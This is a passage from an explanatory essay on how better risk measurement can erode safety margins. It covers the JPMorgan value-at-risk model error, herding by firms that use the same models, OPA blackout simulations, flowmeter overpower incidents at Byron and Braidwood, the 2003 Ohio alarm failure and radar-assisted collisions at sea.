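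At the end of that month the bank approved a new model, which cut the office's value-at-risk from $132 million to $66 million and brought it back within its limit without the office having sold anything. According to a US Senate investigation, the face value of the contracts in the portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of the year. The portfolio had lost about $6.2 billion by the end of 2012.

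The bank's investigators found that employees ran the new model on a series of spreadsheets and copied data between them by hand. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, which probably made the volatility look half as large as it was. In May the bank went back to the old model and corrected its published average for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

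The wrong formula was one of several causes. A value-at-risk of $132 million would not have prepared anyone for a loss of $6.2 billion either, because the measure covers one day and the position had become so large that the traders couldn't sell it in a day, or even a month, without moving the price against themselves. The office also broke its risk limits more than 330 times between January and April, so its managers had many other warnings. The traders might have enlarged the position anyway, because they were trying to rescue trades that were already losing money.

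But the new model removed an obstacle at a critical moment, and the people who wanted to take more risk had influence over how it was measured. An employee of the London office had developed the model, and the office pressed for its quick approval. Errors also get less scrutiny when they free up margin than when they reduce it. If the same formula had doubled the value-at-risk instead, the traders would probably have looked for the mistake within days.

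### When everyone uses the same measurement

Market risk, unlike the wind over a power line, can change when it is measured, because banks buy and sell in response and their trades move prices. *Procyclical Leverage and Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2012) therefore treats leverage and volatility as determining each other, and has to solve for both at once.

The trading firm in the earlier example holds $860 million of investments because measured volatility has dropped to 0.5%. If volatility returns to 1%, the firm has to sell $430 million to get back under its limit. If every $1 billion of sales pushes the price down by 1% and the firm is the only seller, the price falls by 0.43%. The firm then loses about $3 million, which it can easily afford.

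If ten identical firms use the same model, they all have to sell at once. Together they sell $4.3 billion, and the price falls by 4.3%. Each firm loses about $28 million of its $40 million of capital, ten times as much as it would have lost alone. Even at the higher volatility, the fall is more than four standard deviations, so the models' risk estimates will rise further and the firms will have to sell again. Each firm's model could accurately describe the market as it was before the other firms reacted.

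The same process works in reverse during a boom. As measured risk falls, firms buy more, which supports prices and can keep the market calm. Measured risk then falls further, although some of the calm exists only because the firms are still buying.

Something like the example may have happened in August 2007. Several American hedge funds that used similar statistical methods to choose shares lost heavily within a few days, although the share market as a whole rose slightly that week. The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo concluded that at least one fund had probably sold in a hurry, which hurt others that held the same shares. They inferred this from a simulated trading strategy because the funds kept their positions secret.

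The price would fall less if the ten firms used different models, even if some were slightly worse. If half the firms measured volatility over several years and had never doubled their positions, only five would have to sell, and the price would fall by about 2.2%. A supervisor who approves each bank's model separately and always picks the most accurate one could therefore make the whole market more fragile.

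### Long calm periods and later crises

If low measured risk encourages firms to take more risk, banking crises should be more common after long calm periods. Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer tested this in *Learning from History* (2018), using share prices and records of banking crises from 60 countries, going back to 1800 for Britain and the United States. They measured how much share prices varied from month to month in each year and compared that with the country's own long-run trend, because what counts as calm differs between countries. Turkish shares, for example, were always more volatile than most. They estimated each year's trend only from earlier years, because people at the time had no later data.

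After adjustment for factors such as inflation and government debt, the level of volatility didn't predict crises, but long periods of unusually low volatility did. The effect was largest for calm periods of about five years. If volatility averaged one percentage point below its trend over that time, the chance of a banking crisis starting in the following year was about one percentage point higher. That is a large increase, since a typical rich country has a banking crisis only about once every 37 years, or a 2.7% chance each year.

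Danielsson and colleagues also studied how calm periods might lead to crises. In data from 37 countries since the 1960s, lending grew too fast after long periods of low volatility. In 31 countries with data since the 1980s, banks and other financial firms also increased their leverage, and the growth in lending didn't fully explain the increase. Both results fit the idea that lenders and borrowers use up the margin that a calm period seems to reveal.

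The study can't establish that calm causes crises, because cheap credit or a new government policy could first steady the share market and later bring down the banks. It also doesn't show that calm is more dangerous than turmoil. The evidence that unusually high volatility leads to crises was weak, but the estimate was so imprecise that the effect could be as large as that of calm.

The long history also makes it harder to blame risk models alone. Banks had no value-at-risk models for most of those two centuries, and people can become overconfident after a few quiet years without any software. The relationship did get stronger over time, which Danielsson and colleagues attribute mainly to the growing importance of stock markets. A value-at-risk limit adds a rule that allows a larger position whenever measured risk falls.

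### What financial regulators said about AI in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warned that widely used AI models could share weaknesses, and that more advanced AI trading could lead firms to take increasingly correlated positions and act alike under stress, which would amplify shocks. The Bank didn't report that AI traders had already caused such an episode. It also expected benefits, since AI could make markets more efficient.

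In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, told the G20 that regulators were still at an early stage in tracking the risks of AI in finance. The Star's *AI's growth leaves financial regulators struggling to catch up* (2025) reports that the board found significant gaps in regulators' understanding. Authorities that don't know which models firms use and for what can't tell how similar those models are.

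By March 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had seen growing intent among financial firms to deploy advanced AI more widely. The *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) says the committee expected the risks to increase, "potentially rapidly", and asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets. A parliamentary committee had accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that the Bank disagreed and that it said it was running simulations and studying with other countries how AI agents might affect trading.

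Regulators have also observed thinner buffers, but for a different reason. Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report* (2026) reports that leverage in equity markets had increased significantly by July 2026. The Financial Stability Board's *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026) connects rising leverage in bond and equity markets with high valuations, market concentration and optimism about AI. This link is not evidence that investors hold less capital because AI has measured their risks better. The board's main warning about frontier models concerned cyberattacks.

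Regulators' responses so far deal mostly with how each firm manages its own AI. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board proposed 12 sound practices, which it has since made final. Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026) explains that they cover governance across a firm and the stages of developing and using AI. Good governance might well have caught JPMorgan's spreadsheet error, but it would do less to stop ten well-run firms from selling on the same morning because their models all gave the same sell signal.

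A supervisor could test for that problem before a crisis by running many firms' models on the same hypothetical market shock and adding up what the firms would sell. The test would have to account for how the first round of sales changes prices, because holding prices fixed would miss the feedback between firms.

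## Simulations of power grids that adapt over decades

A power grid also adapts to its safety record, but over years. If blackouts are rare, a grid company has little reason to pay for new lines, while demand keeps growing. Researchers study this with simulations because nobody can run the same grid for decades both with and without better-informed operators. In some of these simulations, preventing small blackouts eventually causes more large ones.

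### How the OPA model works

The OPA model is named after Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a power research centre called PSERC and the University of Alaska. As Carreras, Reynolds-Barredo and colleagues explain in *Validating the OPA cascading blackout model on a 19402 bus transmission network*, it simulates one day at a time:

1. Demand rises very slightly, by about 2% over a year, and varies at random around that trend.
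2. Any line may fail by accident. With their settings, this happens somewhere on the grid about once every nine days.
3. The computer looks for a way to supply every customer within the limits of the lines and power stations, and cuts customers off only if it has to.
4. Any line that was overloaded in the process fails with a fixed probability, about 3% in one version. Its power shifts to other lines, and the computer repeats steps 3 and 4 until no more lines fail.
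5. If customers lost power, engineers raise the limits of the lines involved by 7%.

The model also adds generating capacity when the reserve falls below 20%.

### Why the grid returns to the edge

A lightly loaded grid has few blackouts, so engineers upgrade few lines and demand catches up with capacity. Blackouts then become more frequent, and the upgrades that follow restore spare capacity. In one simulation from *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2007), the average line settled at about 70% of its limit.

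The settings above imply that demand growth uses up a 7% upgrade in three to four years. The average line therefore needs an upgrade about that often, and the model upgrades a line only when it is involved in a blackout. If operators prevent some blackouts, the load on the lines rises until other blackouts trigger enough upgrades.

Dobson and colleagues use a simpler model to show why a small change in loading can matter so much. It has 1,000 identical components with random loads, and each failure adds a little load to all the others.

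| Average load, as a share of the load that causes failure | Further failures caused by each failure | Chance of no failures | Chance that all 1,000 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.5 | 61% | Almost none |
| 80% | 1 | 37% | Small |
| 90% | 2 | 14% | 80% |

At 60%, most cascades soon die out, while at 90% they usually end in total collapse. The critical point is 80%, where each failure causes one more on average and a cascade can stop at almost any size.

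### What a power law of blackout sizes means

Near the critical point, blackout sizes follow a power law over a wide range:

chance of a blackout larger than x ≈ C × x^(−α)

C is a constant, and α determines how quickly blackouts become rarer as their size increases. If α is 1, doubling the size halves the chance. *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2016) estimates an α of 0.98 for western North America from 22 years of records. In those records, a blackout of more than 1,000 megawatts happened about once every ten months, and one of more than 10,000 megawatts about once every 11 years.

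In an exponential distribution, each megawatt added to a size threshold reduces the chance of a blackout exceeding it by the same percentage. A distribution of this kind that matched the western figures for blackouts above 500 and 1,000 megawatts would predict one above 10,000 megawatts only once in almost 40,000 years.

Large blackouts also cost more. If cost rises with size to the power of 1.5, a rough estimate that Carreras and colleagues prefer, blackouts above 1,000 megawatts carry almost 12 times as much risk as those between 100 and 1,000. If cost is proportional to size, they still carry two to three times as much. A measure that prevents small blackouts but causes more large ones can therefore do harm even if it reduces the total number.

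### Operators who prevent small outages

Newman, Carreras, Lynch and Dobson (2011), in *Exploring complex systems aspects of blackout risk and mitigation*, used OPA to test such a measure. Their simulated operators prevent overloaded lines from failing unless more than about ten lines are overloaded. The grid then adapts over decades. The table applies the percentage changes they found to a grid that originally had 100 blackouts.

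| Line outages in the blackout | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 83 | 50 | −40% |
| None, or more than 10 | 17 | 35 | +110% |
| All blackouts | 100 | 85 | −15% |

If blackouts in the second row did more than 1.8 times as much damage on average as those in the first, the total damage rose. But the 110% is not for large cascades alone, because the second row also includes blackouts that happened without a line failure, for example because there was too little generation, and some of those may be small. Dobson and colleagues describe a similar test in which blackouts with many line outages did become more common. They compare this with forest fires. If firefighters put out every small fire, brush builds up, and a fire that escapes them can become huge.

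In another of the 2011 tests, average line loading rose slowly and the harm appeared more than 13 simulated years later. At 2% growth a year, demand rises by more than a quarter in that time. A company that reviewed the change after ten years would have seen only the benefit.

Even then, the harm might not be apparent from real blackout counts. If blackouts above 10,000 megawatts became twice as common in western North America, the expected number in 13 years would rise from 1.2 to 2.4, a difference that chance could easily produce. Average line loading would be a more useful warning, since it rises before large blackouts become more common.

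### Stronger lines and more generating reserve

Newman and colleagues got better results from stronger lines and more generating reserve, which either helped or only changed the mix of large and small blackouts. One likely reason is that stronger lines tolerate overloads in large cascades as well as small ones, whereas the simulated operators stop helping once more than about ten lines are overloaded, when help matters most.

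Later simulations support the case for more reliable lines. Carreras, Reynolds-Barredo and colleagues (2019), in *Critical behavior of power transmission network complex dynamics in the OPA model*, varied the chance that an overloaded line fails on an artificial grid with 1,600 nodes, the points that the lines connect. A power law was a credible fit for blackout sizes only when that chance was between about 1.8% and 2.8%. With more reliable lines, they followed a lognormal distribution, whose tail eventually falls faster than a power law. With very unreliable lines, blackouts became more frequent and the power law disappeared again. The pull towards the critical point therefore depends on the equipment, and engineers may be able to weaken it.

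More generating reserve should mainly prevent blackouts caused by a shortage of power. It doesn't by itself add spare capacity to the transmission lines, so a grid with plenty of power stations can still have a cascading failure.

### What the model leaves out

OPA uses a simplified power flow calculation that assumes the same voltage everywhere. It leaves out the time between events and many of the ways real cascades spread, so it can't show whether an operator would have had time to act.

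The assumption of steady demand growth matters more for the delayed harm. If demand were flat, nothing would use up the spare capacity that past upgrades had created. If several data centres opened in one year, they could use it up in much less than 13 years.

Dobson and colleagues say that engineers also respond to near misses and simulated blackouts, though less strongly than to actual blackouts. Many companies plan their grids to survive the loss of any one component, a rule known as n-1. Ren, Dobson and Carreras (2008), in *Long-Term Effect of the n-1 Criterion on Cascading Line Outages*, suggest a way to assess the long-term effects of this rule alongside upgrades to lines involved in recent cascades. Such upgrades would weaken the link between preventing small blackouts and letting the grid become overloaded.

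The model has matched real data fairly well. Carreras and colleagues fitted it to western North America on a simplified map with 1,553 nodes. It also matched the data on a map with 2,504 nodes, after they adjusted the failure probabilities only for the larger number of lines. On the most detailed map, with 19,402 nodes, it failed badly. They traced the problem to branching lines at the edges of the grid, where power can reach customers by only one route. When they made overloaded lines there a tenth as likely to fail, the model matched the data again.

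They had a physical reason for this change, and removing the branches from the map also fixed the problem. But they chose the size of the change to fit the data, which makes the final match less impressive. They also developed the model, and their detailed outage records came from a single company.

This validation covers patterns in blackouts, such as their sizes and how far failures spread, but not whether preventing small blackouts on a real grid leads to larger ones. The similar test that Dobson and colleagues describe used a standard grid with only 118 nodes. Carreras and colleagues later said that networks with fewer than 400 nodes are too small for studying critical behaviour.

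### Whether real grids organise themselves this way

Newman and colleagues say the blackout data suggest a power law but don't prove it. In the 2016 analysis, a power law fitted the megawatts lost in western blackouts well but failed the usual statistical test for eastern ones.

Newer data also show that large events are much more common than an exponential distribution would predict. Ahmad and Dobson (2026), in *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages*, studied six years of records from a company that runs local power lines in the north-eastern United States. They found 558 events with at least ten outages, the largest with 1,540. The sizes roughly followed a power law with an α of 1.3. They also cite five years of data on North American transmission lines that follow a power law. *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations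 in blackout cost* (2025) finds a similar pattern in blackout costs at five American companies.

But a power law doesn't show what caused it. The largest events in Ahmad and Dobson's data came from extreme weather, and a storm can break hundreds of lines without any of them overloading another. In *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems*, Hartmann, Deng and colleagues (2023) found mixed evidence in European and North American records. The timing of equipment failures showed some signs of a grid that organises itself near a critical point, but outage lengths fitted better with companies concentrating limited repair resources where they expect to need them.

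Weron and Simonsen (2005), in *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, questioned self-organisation because the gaps between blackouts did not follow the pattern they expected it to produce. Carreras and colleagues replied in their 2016 analysis that the gaps depend on what triggers blackouts, such as storms, and not on how the grid responds. This removes one objection, but *Scale-free cascading failures* (2024) still finds too little statistical evidence that real grids organise themselves.

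Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020), in *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids*, offer a simpler explanation based on city sizes, which also follow a power law. In their model, failing lines split the grid into pieces, and the largest blackouts happen when a very large city ends up in a piece with too little power. American cities and blackouts have similar values of α. Janicka, Sloothaak and colleagues (2026), in *Heavy tails in dynamic flow networks*, extend the idea to traffic and other networks, but say researchers still disagree about why such large disruptions occur.

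If the city explanation is right, the grid need not use up its margin and return to a critical point, and preventing small blackouts need not cause large ones later. But running lines closer to their limits would still be dangerous, as it is under the critical-point explanation. With the α of 1.37 that Nesti and colleagues use in simulations, their formula implies that raising the permitted load from 70% to 90% of a line's emergency limit makes very large blackouts about 41% more likely, even if cascades spread no further than before.

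### How closely this resembles better situational awareness

Dobson and colleagues say that preventing small outages in the model represents more effective operation of the grid. An AI adviser could help prevent small outages by spotting overloads early and suggesting how to relieve them. But it could be least reliable in large emergencies, which are rare in its training data. The simulated operators have a similar limit, since they can handle only about ten overloads.

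But in OPA, operators leave planners no record of the outages they prevent, and engineers upgrade a line only after a blackout. A real monitoring system can record every overload that operators relieved and show that the average load is rising. If planners treat those records as near misses and strengthen the lines, better awareness replaces the warning that small blackouts used to give. The model's result is more plausible if planners instead take the lack of blackouts as proof that the grid has spare capacity.

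In the OPA model, the safety margin shrinks because upgrades come too late, not because anyone decides to use it. Demand grows at the same rate however large the margin is. Dynamic line ratings, by contrast, let a company send more power on the same day, so any harm could come much sooner than in the simulation. They can also lower a limit that is too high, which outage prevention in OPA does not do.

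Researchers could test this difference with two versions of the model. In one, every overload that operators relieve would lead to an upgrade, as a blackout does now. In the other, the company would respond to each quiet year by connecting more customers. Comparing the two after several simulated decades would show how much of the harm comes from preventing small blackouts and how much from what the company does afterwards.

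## Incidents in which operators relied on a wrong or missing measurement

Unlike simulated grid operators, who always know which lines are overloaded, real operators know only what their instruments show them. Incident reports describe what happened when those instruments gave wrong readings or none. In one unusually well-documented case, a more precise meter led the staff of four American nuclear reactors to run them above their licensed power for years.

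### The 2% allowance

A nuclear plant's licence sets the most heat its reactor may produce. Operators calculate this heat from the flow of water into the steam generators and the heat the water gains there, and then set their other power instruments to match. According to the transcript of the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards 514th Meeting* (2004), the flow of this feedwater accounts for about 80% of the uncertainty in the result. (The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the US regulator.)

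The traditional flow meter is a venturi, a narrow piece of pipe in which water speeds up and loses pressure. The drop in pressure shows the flow. Deposits can build up in the narrow part and make the meter read too high. Operators then think the reactor is producing more heat than it is, so they run it below its limit.

Until 2000, US rules required companies analysing accidents in which a reactor loses its coolant to assume that it had been running 2% above its licensed power, to allow for measurement error. *Final Safety Evaluation Associated for EPRI Technical Report 3002018337* (James, 2023) gives the example of a reactor licensed for 3,500 megawatts of heat, whose owner had to show that it would be safe at 3,570. Since 2000, a company that can demonstrate a smaller error may use that instead. If the error is 0.6%, or 21 megawatts, the NRC can raise the licensed limit to 3,549 megawatts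 without changing the accident analysis. This reduction in margin is tempting, as it was on the invented power line, and it also leaves less margin to cover a hidden bias.

A company can also use a better meter without asking for a higher limit. If deposits make the venturi read 2% too high, correcting the reading lets the reactor run at the power its licence already allows, and companies could do this without an NRC review. The NRC's *Overpower Issues with Ultrasonic Flow Measurement (UFM)* (2004) counts 30 American reactors that used an ultrasonic meter called Crossflow, 17 of them to correct a reading and 13 to support a licensed increase. A correction should not use up safety margin, but it does if the original reading was right.

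### Byron and Braidwood

The power company Exelon owned Byron and Braidwood, sister stations in Illinois with two reactors each. Their Crossflow meters clamped onto the outside of the feedwater pipes and sent two beams of ultrasound across the water, a known distance apart. Eddies in the water disturbed one beam and then the other, and the delay gave the speed of the flow. Engineers divided the Crossflow reading by the venturi meter's reading and entered the ratio into the plant computer. A ratio of 0.98 reduced the calculated flow by 2%, so operators could raise the power until the display showed 100% again.

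*Byron Station, Unit 1, Licensed Thermal Power Limit Verification* (Jury, 2003) gives the new meter's largest error as 0.69% of the flow, compared with 1.07% for the venturis. But in tests in May and June 1999, the same technique gave a correction of about 2% at Byron and only 1% at Braidwood. Exelon's *Byron Thermal Power Measurement* (2003) lists the checks that followed, including a test with two ultrasonic instruments, a review by the vendor and a comparison with other plants, where the average correction was 1.7%. Braidwood began to use the meters in June 1999 and Byron in May 2000.

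In 2001 and 2002 the reactors also got a 5% increase in licensed power that didn't depend on the ultrasonic meters. Braidwood reached the new level, but Byron 1 couldn't because its turbine or steam valves could not take enough steam. One possible explanation was that the reactor was already making more heat than the display showed.

In February 2002 an internal review found signs that Byron was using up its fuel unusually fast, and the station removed the correction. Exelon's fuel specialists then decided that fuel use was within the predicted range, and the station restored it. In March the company and the vendor checked the pipes, sensors, cables and software and concluded that the meters were working as designed. Another investigation ended in October but could not explain why the two stations differed. The station noted that the investigation's own evaluator dissented, but decided that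 the meters were within tolerance and Byron was within its licensed limit.

In January 2003, *Bases for Concern Regarding Byron Thermal Power Operating Point* (Rebstock, 2003), written by an NRC engineer, set out twelve reasons to doubt this. Rebstock pointed out that Byron was generating more electricity at a reported 97.9% of full power than Braidwood was at 100%. Several other instruments also suggested that Byron's power was higher than reported. Each discrepancy might have been within the normal error for that instrument, but they were all in the same direction. If six independent instruments are each as likely to read high as low, all six will read high only 1 time in 64. Rebstock also noted that Exelon did not seem to have considered whether Braidwood's meters might be the ones in error.

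Two weeks later, Zwolinski raised much of this with Exelon for the NRC and asked for proof that Byron 1 was within its limit (*Licensed Thermal Power*, 2003). Jury replied for Exelon in February that it was. The NRC was still asking questions in July (*Licensed Thermal Power, Byron Station, Unit 1*, 2003).

Exelon had meanwhile started a new series of tests. One compared an ultrasonic reading from the main feedwater pipe with the sum of the readings from the four branches it feeds. Braidwood 1 passed in May. In August the two figures for Byron 1 differed by 1.572%, though chance could explain a difference of at most 0.70%. Engineers also found noise in the signals from some of the branch meters. Byron went back to its venturi readings and reduced power on both reactors, and Braidwood 2 followed three days later.

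| Reactor | Excess power, first notices (August 2003) | Exelon's estimate (September 2003) | Final worst case (March 2004) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byron 1 | About 1.5% | 1.6% | 2.62% |
| Byron 2 | About 0.6% | 0.4% | 1.88% |
| Braidwood 1 | None | None | 1.07% |
| Braidwood 2 | Up to 0.8% | 0.3% | 1.21% |

The August figures come from the NRC's *Event Notification Report for September 1, 2003* (2003) and the September figures from Exelon's *Byron Station Thermal Power Measurement* (2003). Both were written on the assumption that the ultrasonic meter on the main pipe was right, because its signal had no noise. Engineers then measured the flow at Byron independently with a radioactive tracer. Kuczynski's *Supplement One to Licensee Event Report (LER) 454-2003-003-00* (2004) reports that the old venturis had been accurate and that the meter on the main pipe was wrong too. Because the whole correction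 was an error, the final figures for Byron use the largest correction the station ever applied.

Byron 1's final figure is almost four times the largest error Exelon had claimed for the meter. The final figures for Braidwood come from *CROSSFLOW*, a draft NRC evaluation (Lyon, 2006). Comparing instruments of the same design is a poor way to detect a fault they may share. Braidwood 1 had passed its comparison test, presumably because its meters were all wrong by similar amounts, and the same kind of comparison had found nothing in the March 2002 review of Byron.

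The meters also explain only part of the difference Rebstock noticed. Adjusted to the same reported power, Byron generated 4% more electricity than Braidwood, but the final figures for the first reactor at each station differ by only about 1.5 percentage points. Something else about the plants must have differed too, which may be one reason the reviewers found it so hard to identify the cause.

Exelon first blamed pressure pulses in the pipes, which created the noise. After the tracer test, Kuczynski called that explanation incomplete. Lyon adds that the vendor had calibrated the meter in a laboratory with long, straight pipes, where the flow settles into a regular pattern. Power plants rarely have room for such pipes, and in some plants the water swirled as it passed the meter. Kuczynski also mentions a "lack of questioning attitude" and says staff had not used a diagnostic tool that could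 have revealed the noise.

### How much margin was left

No accident followed. At worst, Byron 1 exceeded its licensed power by more than the 2% that the old rule allowed for measurement error. Exelon's fuel department and Westinghouse, which sold the meter, then checked the plant's accident analyses at 102.62% of licensed power plus another 2% for measurement error. That is about 3,750 megawatts of heat, compared with a licensed limit of 3,587. Kuczynski reports that every analysis still met its safety criteria. Both companies had an interest in that result, but an NRC official told the advisory committee in 2004 that errors of this size were very small compared with the plants' safety margins.

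The industry took the failure more seriously than the physical danger might suggest. The NRC's *FOIA/PA-2008-0046* (2008), an index of released documents, lists a letter to Exelon's employees titled "INPO Classifies Overpower Condition as Significant". INPO is the industry's own safety organisation.

The reactors' safe operation over those years is much weaker evidence than the accident analyses. The margin exists mainly for rare accidents such as a large pipe break, and none of the four reactors had one.

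### Fort Calhoun, and better meters

In January 2004, less than five months after Byron reduced its power, the NRC approved a Crossflow-based increase in the licensed power of Fort Calhoun, in Nebraska, from 1,500 to 1,524 megawatts. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Westinghouse then told the owner that the meter might not be accurate enough. In May, before the plant had used the increase, the owner asked the NRC to reverse it, which the NRC did within a week.

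According to Lyon, both reactors at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland ran above their limit from July 2003 to September 2005, while their owner was trying to show that Crossflow was accurate enough for a licensed increase.

The NRC had approved the meter in March 2000 on the basis that it could measure the flow to within 0.5%. Lyon found that the calibration could shift by about that much before the meter raised an alarm, and recommended withdrawing the approval. In September 2007 the NRC suspended the approval for new uses until the problems were resolved. It let plants already using Crossflow continue if they made sure the meter was working properly, mainly because the effect on safety was small. The NRC's *Ultrasonic Flow Meter (UFM) Assessment* calls the matter a "limited safety concern" with significant economic and political implications.

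Clamp-on meters from a rival company, Caldon, had problems too. River Bend in Louisiana had been running about 2% above its limit, and its operators found out only when replacing the clamp-on meter with Caldon's more accurate in-line one. The in-line meter, a section of pipe with built-in sensors, sends several beams through different parts of the flow, so it depends less on assumptions about the flow's shape.

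In *Power Uprates Through Ultrasonic Feed Water Flow Measurement*, Fathimani, Marko and colleagues (2007) count 21 cases of excess power at reactors using clamp-on meters from the two companies. They also report that 35 American reactors had received approval to use Caldon's in-line meters for licensed power increases. These increases totalled 1,534 megawatts of heat, about as much as the Fort Calhoun reactor produced. One author worked for the manufacturer of the in-line meters.

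Fathimani and colleagues say the NRC accepted such increases because a more precise meter makes excess power less likely, even at a higher licensed limit. Whether it does depends on how much of the margin a plant uses. With a stated error of 0.3%, an increase of 1.4% leaves a margin of 0.6% below the power assumed in the accident analysis, twice the error. An increase of 1.7% leaves a margin of 0.3%, which just equals the error, as the margin did under the old rule.

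Byron and Braidwood eventually joined them. Exelon (2011) asked for a licensed increase at all four reactors, this time with the in-line meter. In January 2014 the NRC drafted the *Issuance of Amendments Regarding Measurement Uncertainty Recapture Power Uprate* (2014) to allow the increase, and found in its draft evaluation that the plants' power monitoring met its guidance. Licences for such increases typically let a plant stay at the higher power for only 48 or 72 hours if the meter fails.

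### A smaller error without a new meter

In August 2023 the NRC accepted an EPRI method that could justify similar increases with the instruments a plant already has. A plant's readings have to agree with the laws of physics. For example, the flow in a main pipe must equal the total flow in its branches. The method uses many such relationships to treat different instruments as if they measured the same thing, and combines their readings into one estimate of the feedwater flow.

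This is a systematic version of what Rebstock did by hand, so it might have revealed the problem at Byron. But James notes that the calculated error of the combined figure can never be larger than that of the individual readings, even if one of them is wrong. Suppose two instruments, each with a standard error of 1, read 100 and 104. The formula combines them into 102 with a standard error of 0.7, although the readings clearly conflict. EPRI's method has a check for this. In the example, it would reject any combined value more than 0.7 away from the original reading, but it can't detect an error that moves all the readings together.

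The NRC staff found that the method could fail dangerously by underestimating either the flow or the error in the flow. They couldn't calculate how likely either failure was, so they studied a reasonable worst case and attached eleven conditions to the approval.

### The alarms that stopped in Ohio

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost electricity. An American and Canadian task force traced the start of the blackout to the area around Cleveland and Akron, where the company FirstEnergy ran the grid.

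At 14:14 the software that sounded alarms in FirstEnergy's control room stalled without warning. The operators relied on it to tell them when something changed, and took the silence to mean that nothing had. The computer that ran the alarm software failed at 14:41, and its backup failed 13 minutes later. Technicians had restarted the main computer by 15:08, but the alarms still weren't working, and the technicians didn't check them with the operators.

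Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major power lines sagged into trees and shut down. They were carrying about 44%, 88% and 93% of their rated current, so the operators had not overloaded them. The ratings applied only if nothing was growing too close to the wires, but FirstEnergy had let the trees get too tall. Each time a line shut down, more current shifted to the remaining lines.

FirstEnergy's operators received warnings by phone. At 14:32 a neighbouring company called about a line that had briefly shut down, but the operators had seen no alarm for it. Other callers reported trouble over the next hour. The organisation that monitored the wider region might have noticed the danger, but its analysis software was not working for most of the afternoon. An analyst had switched off the software's automatic updates to fix a problem and forgotten to switch them back on.

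Just before 16:06 another major line shut down, and the failure spread across the region within minutes. The task force estimated that FirstEnergy could have prevented the spread by cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before that line shut down. That is about 2.4% of the 61,800 megawatts that customers eventually lost.

The task force blamed poor situational awareness, the trees, FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its own system's weaknesses, and inadequate support from the regional organisations. Its simulations showed that at 15:05, just before the first of the three lines failed, the grid could still have survived the loss of any single component. The operators therefore had some margin then, and working alarms would have alerted them when they lost it.

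The FirstEnergy case is evidence that people who depend on a warning system may stop looking for trouble themselves, but nothing in it suggests that the company had loaded its lines more heavily because it had an alarm system. A fallback limit would not have helped, because nobody in the control room knew that the alarms had failed.

### Radar and speed in fog

Long before radar, ships in fog had to go at a moderate speed, which courts often took to mean that a ship should be able to stop within half the distance its crew could see. Radar let officers detect other ships many miles away, and some captains saw less reason to slow down.

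On the night of 25 July 1956, the Italian liner *Andrea Doria* was approaching New York in thick fog. Its captain had slowed only from 23 knots to about 22. The Swedish liner *Stockholm* was coming the other way at 18 knots and had not yet entered the fog. Officers on each ship saw the other on radar but reached opposite conclusions about how they would pass. The *Andrea Doria*'s captain expected to pass with the *Stockholm* on the right and turned slightly left to make more room. The officer on the *Stockholm* expected to pass with the other ship on the left and turned right. The *Stockholm* hit the *Andrea Doria*'s side, and 51 people died.

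The two ships were approaching each other at a combined speed of about 40 knots. The *Andrea Doria*'s crew first detected the *Stockholm* about 17 nautical miles away, which gave them roughly 25 minutes. The officers on each ship saw the other's lights only within about two miles, which left three minutes at most.

Radar in 1956 showed another ship's position but not its course, which an officer had to work out by plotting several positions and drawing a line through them. Witnesses at the hearings in New York said that nobody on the *Andrea Doria* had done so. In terms of situational awareness, the officers perceived the other ship but projected its course badly. The owners settled out of court early in 1957, so no judge decided how much blame belonged to the speed, the missing plot or the *Stockholm*'s turn.

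Later radar sets plotted automatically, but this didn't solve the problem. In May 2003 the container ship *P&O Nedlloyd Vespucci* collided with the yacht *Wahkuna* while crossing the English Channel in fog at 25 knots. Visibility was about 50 metres, a distance the ship covered in four seconds. Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch found that the ship's captain had trusted the accuracy of the automatic plot too much and had therefore accepted a very small passing distance. It also criticised the ship's speed. The yacht's skipper had misunderstood the rules for fog and could not use his radar effectively. All five people on the yacht survived.

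These inquiries show that crews with radar went too fast in fog, but not that they would have gone slower without it. Passenger liner captains were under pressure to keep to their timetables before radar existed, and some kept up their speed in fog then too.

### Why these cases can't give a rate

At Byron and in Ohio, people had evidence that something was wrong well before they acted on it. Byron's staff knew about the electricity output and the signs of rapid fuel use, and FirstEnergy's operators were getting phone calls. The officers of the *Andrea Doria* could have obtained such evidence by making a few pencil marks. In each case, the people in charge put too much trust in an instrument or in the absence of an alarm. Better information clearly led operators to run closer to a limit only at Byron and Braidwood, where no one was hurt.

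Such cases don't show that people usually trust their instruments too much, because investigators rarely write reports about crews who doubted the radar and slowed down. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the important warnings look more obvious than they were at the time.

A count of collisions can mislead without a count of all the ships at risk. Suppose 90% of the ships that collide in fog have radar. If 90% of all ships sailing in fog have it, radar makes no difference to the risk. If 99% have it, ships with radar are much safer than the others. Inquiries into collisions provide the percentage for ships that collided, but not for all ships sailing in fog.

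A rough number of users is available for Crossflow. The NRC counted excess power at six plants and listed 30 reactors that used the meter in early 2004, though some plants have two reactors, and others had used it earlier. A rate calculated from these figures could be far too low, because a plant finds out that its meter reads low only if somebody compares it with something better. A meter that reads high is even less likely to appear in an incident report, because the owner loses some electricity but breaks no rule. To find out how often the meter was wrong, and by how much, the NRC would have needed a tracer test at every reactor that used it, including those where nobody suspected a problem.

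## Evidence on AI advisers in control rooms

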